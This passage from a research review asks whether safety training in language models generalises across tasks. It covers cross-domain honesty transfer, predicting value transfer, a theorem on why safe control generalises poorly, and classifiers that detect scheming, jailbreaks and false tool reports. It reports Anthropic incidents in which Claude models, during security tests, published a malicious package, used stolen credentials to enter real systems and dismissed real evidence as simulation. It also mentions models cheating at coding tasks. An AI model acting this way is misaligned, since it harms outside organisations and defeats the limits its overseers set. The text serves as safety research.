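The trained traits were also harder to undo. A prompt telling the model to give poor medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through any of the reinforcement learning. This second comparison is weaker because the standard reinforcement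 learning mixture might have given similar protection. Tice and colleagues, however, found that their documents about aligned AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

### Does good conduct have to be taught in many domains?

Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of the standard data with conversations, all about health, that rewarded beneficial behaviour, then tested the model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17, with 14 significant improvements and one significant decline. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%.

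Training a model on better medical advice affected whether it cheated at coding. This counts against the view that developers must always show a model good conduct in many kinds of situation, because training that only taught responses to particular situations should have had little effect on coding. Coverage of the test domain is not a plausible explanation either. In the opposite experiment, the researchers left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health tests, including some scored against criteria written by physicians.

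In CoinRun, varied layouts alone did not teach the intended goal. In the health experiment, by contrast, data from a single domain worked when the reward targeted traits that matter in many domains. An honest answer about an uncertain diagnosis looks very different from an honest report of a failed coding task, but a language model may already represent both as honesty. If so, training on only one can change both.

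However, this result does not show that broad data is unnecessary. Only the added 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data was narrow, and the rest was the standard mixture. The model had also already been through broad pretraining, which is probably where it learned to connect honesty in medicine with honesty in coding. The small CoinRun agent had no comparable knowledge.

More domains might still have helped. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not compare equal amounts of health-only and multi-domain data on the same tests. The health-only model's average gain of 11.3 points came from 19 evaluations, so it is not comparable with the 9.1 points from all 53. Nadaf made this kind of comparison with bad data. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four domains produced more broad misalignment than Nadaf could explain by combining the effects of the separate domains or by variety alone.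 The result comes from one model, but it suggests that breadth can strengthen behaviour that would already generalise from a single domain.

It is also unclear how far out of distribution these tests are. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the tests of deception and coding cheats may both depend on the tendency towards honesty that they trained, even though the added data did not cover those domains. This is encouraging for developers if the important failures share a few underlying traits, but much less so if a future failure depends on a trait that nobody thought to train.

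### Predicting which values will transfer

Training a model to have a good trait can have bad side effects, so transfer would be more useful to developers if they could predict it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In October 2026 they measured such effects systematically, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution.

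They fine-tuned four open models on one value at a time, for 49 of the values, and tested how each version handled all 66. The tests described situations in which two values recommended different actions. If a model acted in line with value $v_2$ at a rate $a$ before training on value $v_1$, and at a rate $a'$ afterwards, the transfer from $v_1$ to $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

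For instance, if training on honesty raises the rate at which a model acts fairly from 60% to 80%, it closes half of the gap to 100%, so $G = 0.5$. If the rate falls from 60% to 45%, $G = -0.25$.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these numbers from the models before this training. For each value, they recorded the model's internal activations on responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it, and used the average difference as the value's vector. Values with similar vectors should affect each other more. The similarity of these vectors had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured transfer. The similarity of the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05.

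A developer who reads a list of values and guesses which ones belong together may therefore be wrong about what training will do. The internal vectors are a better but still rough guide, since a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. A similarity measure is also the same in both directions, while training on one value may affect another more than the reverse. This symmetry accounts for little of the shortfall, because a perfect symmetric measure could have reached a correlation of about 0.89.

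The vectors also helped predict how well a combination of values would hold up under pressure. Liu and colleagues trained one model on each of 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a message that made the model appear to have already acted against its values, and checked whether it returned to them. Sets with more similar vectors held up better, with a correlation of 0.43, while the similarity of the written descriptions was not significantly related to robustness. Training on a more varied list of values may make each of them easier to override, but the experiment compared randomly chosen sets and did not test whether dissimilarity itself was the cause.

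## Where safety training did not carry over: new agent tasks, misalignment classifiers and real systems

OpenAI's health experiment suggested that a model can learn honesty in one field and apply it in others. But other evidence from 2026 showed that safe conduct often did not carry over. It includes a mathematical argument that safety can be harder to generalise than skill, an experiment on classifiers that flag misconduct, and incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

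### Why safety may be harder to generalise than skill

A delivery drone's direct routes to two neighbouring addresses are almost the same. If a no-fly zone is in the way, the safe routes may go round opposite sides of it. A drone that has learned the safe route to one address may therefore take an unsafe route to the other.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, make this idea precise. They argue that the mapping from a task to its safe execution can be more complex than the mapping from the task to its execution alone. They measure complexity by the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest change in a mapping's output relative to the change in its input:

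$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{V_1 \ne V_2} \frac{\lVert f(V_1) - f(V_2)\rVert}{\lVert V_1 - V_2\rVert}$$

A high constant means that similar tasks can need very different behaviour. Earlier theory links this to difficulty generalising, but Slutzky and colleagues do not prove the link for their own setting.

Their theorem is about controllers for a simple system with state $x_t$, action $u_t$ and disturbance $w_t$:

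$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Dw_t$$

The controller tries to keep the state near zero at the lowest total cost, $\sum_t (x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t)$. The matrix $Q$ is the task, because it sets how much each kind of deviation matters, while $R$ sets the cost of acting and stays fixed. The "unsafe" controller minimises the expected cost under random disturbances. The safe one minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Both choose the action $u_t = K(Q)x_t$, and the theorem compares how sharply $K$ depends on the task:

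$$\text{Lip}(K_{safe}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2 + 4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{unsafe})$$

$\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. It is highest when deviations last longest in the direction where actions are strongest and require the least effort.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- Deviations must die away quickly without any control.
- The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and commute with one another and with $R$, so that the system splits into separate one-dimensional problems.
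- In at least one of the directions that determine $\alpha$, deviations must partly persist from one step to the next and disturbances must have some effect.

Even then, the coefficient in front of $\text{Lip}(K_{unsafe})$ can be below one, and then the theorem does not establish that safety is more complex. When Slutzky and colleagues estimated the two constants for random four-dimensional systems, the safe constant was consistently larger, including when the assumptions failed.

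### A one-dimensional example

The one-dimensional case has an exact solution. Let $B = R = 1$ and $A = 0.1$, so that a tenth of any deviation remains at the next step, and let the task $q$ range from 0 to 1. The unsafe controller's correction, as a fraction of the deviation, rises smoothly from 0 to about 0.05 over that range. The safe controller's correction is $q/0.9$ until $q$ reaches 0.09, where it equals 0.1 and cancels the remaining deviation. It stays at 0.1 for every higher $q$.

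At its steepest, the safe mapping has a slope of 1.11 and the unsafe mapping 0.101, a ratio of 11. The theorem guarantees a ratio of only 1.67. If $A$ is 0.25, the theorem's coefficient falls to 0.67, but the true ratio is 5.

Slutzky and colleagues point out that the coefficient can be arbitrarily large. In this example, the ratio grows without limit as $A$ approaches zero, but the safe correction never exceeds $A$, so the ratio is largest when the system hardly needs a controller.

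### Can more training tasks solve the problem?

The theorem does not rule out success through more data. The safe mapping in the example consists of two straight lines, so an agent that interpolates between training tasks could learn it from three tasks, at $q = 0$, 0.09 and 1. An agent trained on a thousand tasks with $q$ above 0.09 would see the same correction every time and could be badly wrong below that point. The range of training tasks matters more than their number in this example, which supports the case for broad training data.

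However, a developer may not know where the steep part is. To limit the error everywhere without that knowledge, they must space training tasks more closely as the Lipschitz constant rises. If the constant is 11 times higher, the gaps must be 11 times smaller. That requires about 11 times as many tasks if tasks differ in one respect, but about $11^3 = 1{,}331$ times as many if they differ in three. This is a worst-case estimate, but it shows how more data could work in principle and still be impractical.

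Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for the "infinite sample limit", where the agent imitates its teacher perfectly on every training task. The theorem does not cover what happens as the number of training tasks grows.

### Agents that imitate safe and unsafe teachers

Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. For the linear system and the quadcopter, the table gives the squared error as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's action. For the customer records, it gives the percentage of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

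| Mismatch with the teacher (%) | Training tasks | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, unsafe teacher | 800 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Linear system, safe teacher | 800 | 0.02 | 40.2 |
| Quadcopter, unsafe teacher | 30 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| Quadcopter, teacher avoids forbidden areas | 30 | 0.006 | 1.4 |
| Quadcopter, teacher prepares for disturbances | 30 | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| Customer records, unsafe teacher | 24 | 15.8 | 16.9 |
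| Customer records, safe teacher | 24 | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The agents imitated both kinds of teacher about equally well on tasks they had trained on, but on new tasks they were much worse at imitating the safe teacher than the other kind. A developer therefore can't conclude that an agent will do new tasks safely just because it can do them and was safe on old ones.

The simulated quadcopter had to fly to a target position. In one version it also had to avoid 25 forbidden cubes, and the agent could learn where they were only from its teacher's flights to 30 targets. In the customer-records experiment, a small Llama model created and updated records through a web browser. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as telling the user before saving personal information and giving a warning before entering a phone number of the wrong length.

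These errors measure disagreement with the teacher, not harm. A quadcopter could differ slightly from its teacher without hitting any cubes. In the customer-records experiment, a correct warning counted as an error if its wording differed from the teacher's. This would add more errors for the safe teacher's student, because safe behaviour includes more messages to the user.

Slutzky and colleagues did not vary the number of tasks systematically, but they ran a second version of the linear experiment in which a network learned the controllers directly from 64,000 training tasks instead of learning actions from 800. The error on unseen tasks was 12.7% for the safe controller and 0.14% for the unsafe one. More tasks probably helped, but the safe controller's error was still about 90 times larger than the unsafe one's, and the two versions of the experiment differed in other ways.

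Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks is not enough and that safety needs fundamentally different approaches, but their experiments are too narrow to support that for large language models. In the customer-records experiment, the teacher was GPT-5.2, a broadly trained model that received the seven rules in its prompt and provided safe demonstrations for all 30 tasks. The student received only the demonstrations. Safe behaviour may be a simpler function of the task for a model that already understands the rules than for one that has to infer them. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for internal representations that simplify this relationship, and broad pretraining is one possible source of them.

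### More kinds of safety data for a classifier

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) varied the kinds of safety data used to train classifiers that read a conversation and flag misconduct by the AI. The basic training data contained ordinary safe and harmful answers but excluded seven categories of misconduct. The researchers then added some of those categories and tested each classifier on a category it had not seen.

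The table shows results for classifiers based on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. "Any of six classifiers" means that at least one of six classifiers, each trained on one of the other categories, flagged the conversation. "One classifier, all six" is a single classifier trained on all six of those categories together. Each classifier used a threshold at which it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

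| Misconduct flagged (%) | Basic data | Any of six classifiers | One classifier, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| False reports about tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

When the score in the last column is higher than the one before it, Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to learning from varied data in a single model, because both scores include any benefit from one category resembling another. The gain appeared for scheming in all six language models they tried, but for most other categories it appeared in only some. They conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

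That comparison puts varied training data at a disadvantage, however, because each of the six classifiers can raise its own false alarms. Together they could wrongly flag up to 6% of safe conversations, while the single classifier flags 1%. Compared with training on the basic data, training on all six other categories raised detection in 37 of 42 combinations of model and category. Detection did not change in two and fell in three, by at most 3.4 points. Detection of scheming rose by 34 to 58 points.

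Some of these gains came from adding categories similar to the one being tested, rather than from variety. Adding only examples of hidden tool use raised detection of false reports about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, almost as much as adding all six categories, which also meant adding more examples. Training on insecure code, however, lowered this classifier's detection of scheming from 37.1% to 30.7%.

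The results on insecure code are the clearest evidence against relying on varied training data. No classifier detected more than 10.2% of it, even when trained on all six other categories. This experiment tests whether a classifier recognises misconduct, not whether a model behaves well, but a safety-trained model also has to recognise that an action is wrong in an unfamiliar setting.

### Claude models in real systems

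In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident and examines why the models did it. In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

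In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic reran a key decision with stronger evidence, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned this route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the host was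 on the public internet.

The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. In reruns, it interacted with the company's system 69% of the time, and 23% of the time when a notice on the system said access was not permitted. An internal research model decided it was on a replica of the internet. It stopped when it recognised a real company, but in reruns from that point it stopped only 5.5% of the time. An early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon an impossible task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then attacked outside systems that it took to be part of the exercise.

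### What is known about their training

Anthropic has published only part of what these models trained on. For Mythos 5, it had prepared a few reinforcement learning environments to teach appropriate limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. It chose the version without them because employees found it more useful and its slightly worse alignment scores were within normal variation. That version's training also penalised asking the user unnecessary questions. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the environments was a mistake and probably made the model more misaligned.

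Another possible cause is that many training environments were simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were not real, which was true in training. Anthropic suggests that such training may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are uncertain. If so, this assumption was a shortcut, like the fixed position of the coin in CoinRun, and adding more simulated environments might not remove it. But these excuses became rarer during training, so reward does not seem to have strengthened the habit.

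The incidents cannot show what was missing from the training. The four models differed in many ways, and each faced a different situation. The tests also contributed to the incidents because their instructions didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic's reruns changed the information given to a model but not its training, so they can identify information that would have stopped it but not training that would have. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

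The configuration error does not explain everything either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Was the safety data too narrow?

A supporter of broad data could reply that these failures happened because the safety training was too narrow. The quadcopter learned from 30 targets, the basic classifier was trained on a restricted set of harmful conversations, and Mythos 5's training lacked environments that might have taught it to stop.

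Anthropic has partly tested this explanation for Mythos 5. It took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a larger and more varied set of alignment environments. It then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The copy averaged about 2.8 after this training, compared with 5.2 before it and 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. This supports the explanation, but some of the environments taught a closely related lesson, to stop when blocked, so the improvement may have come from targeted data rather than from variety.

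The evidence from newer models is mixed. In a simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic thinks that updated training environments, including those for alignment, made the newer models less prone to biased reasoning. But the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took such actions in only 21% and 22% of runs. The newer training may therefore have corrected a problem that was unusually bad in Mythos 5 without making models safer than those that came before Mythos 5.

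The reply is also hard to disprove, because after any failure someone can say that the training data should have included that situation. To test it, developers would have to define broad safety training in advance, then measure the model's behaviour in situations that did not influence the choice of data. Kutasov and colleagues came close to such a test when they added tools and varied instructions to Claude's training environments without changing the users' requests.

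Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has now added one to its pre-release tests. This will help show whether later models still have this fault, but the scenario can no longer serve as a test of how models handle an unforeseen situation.
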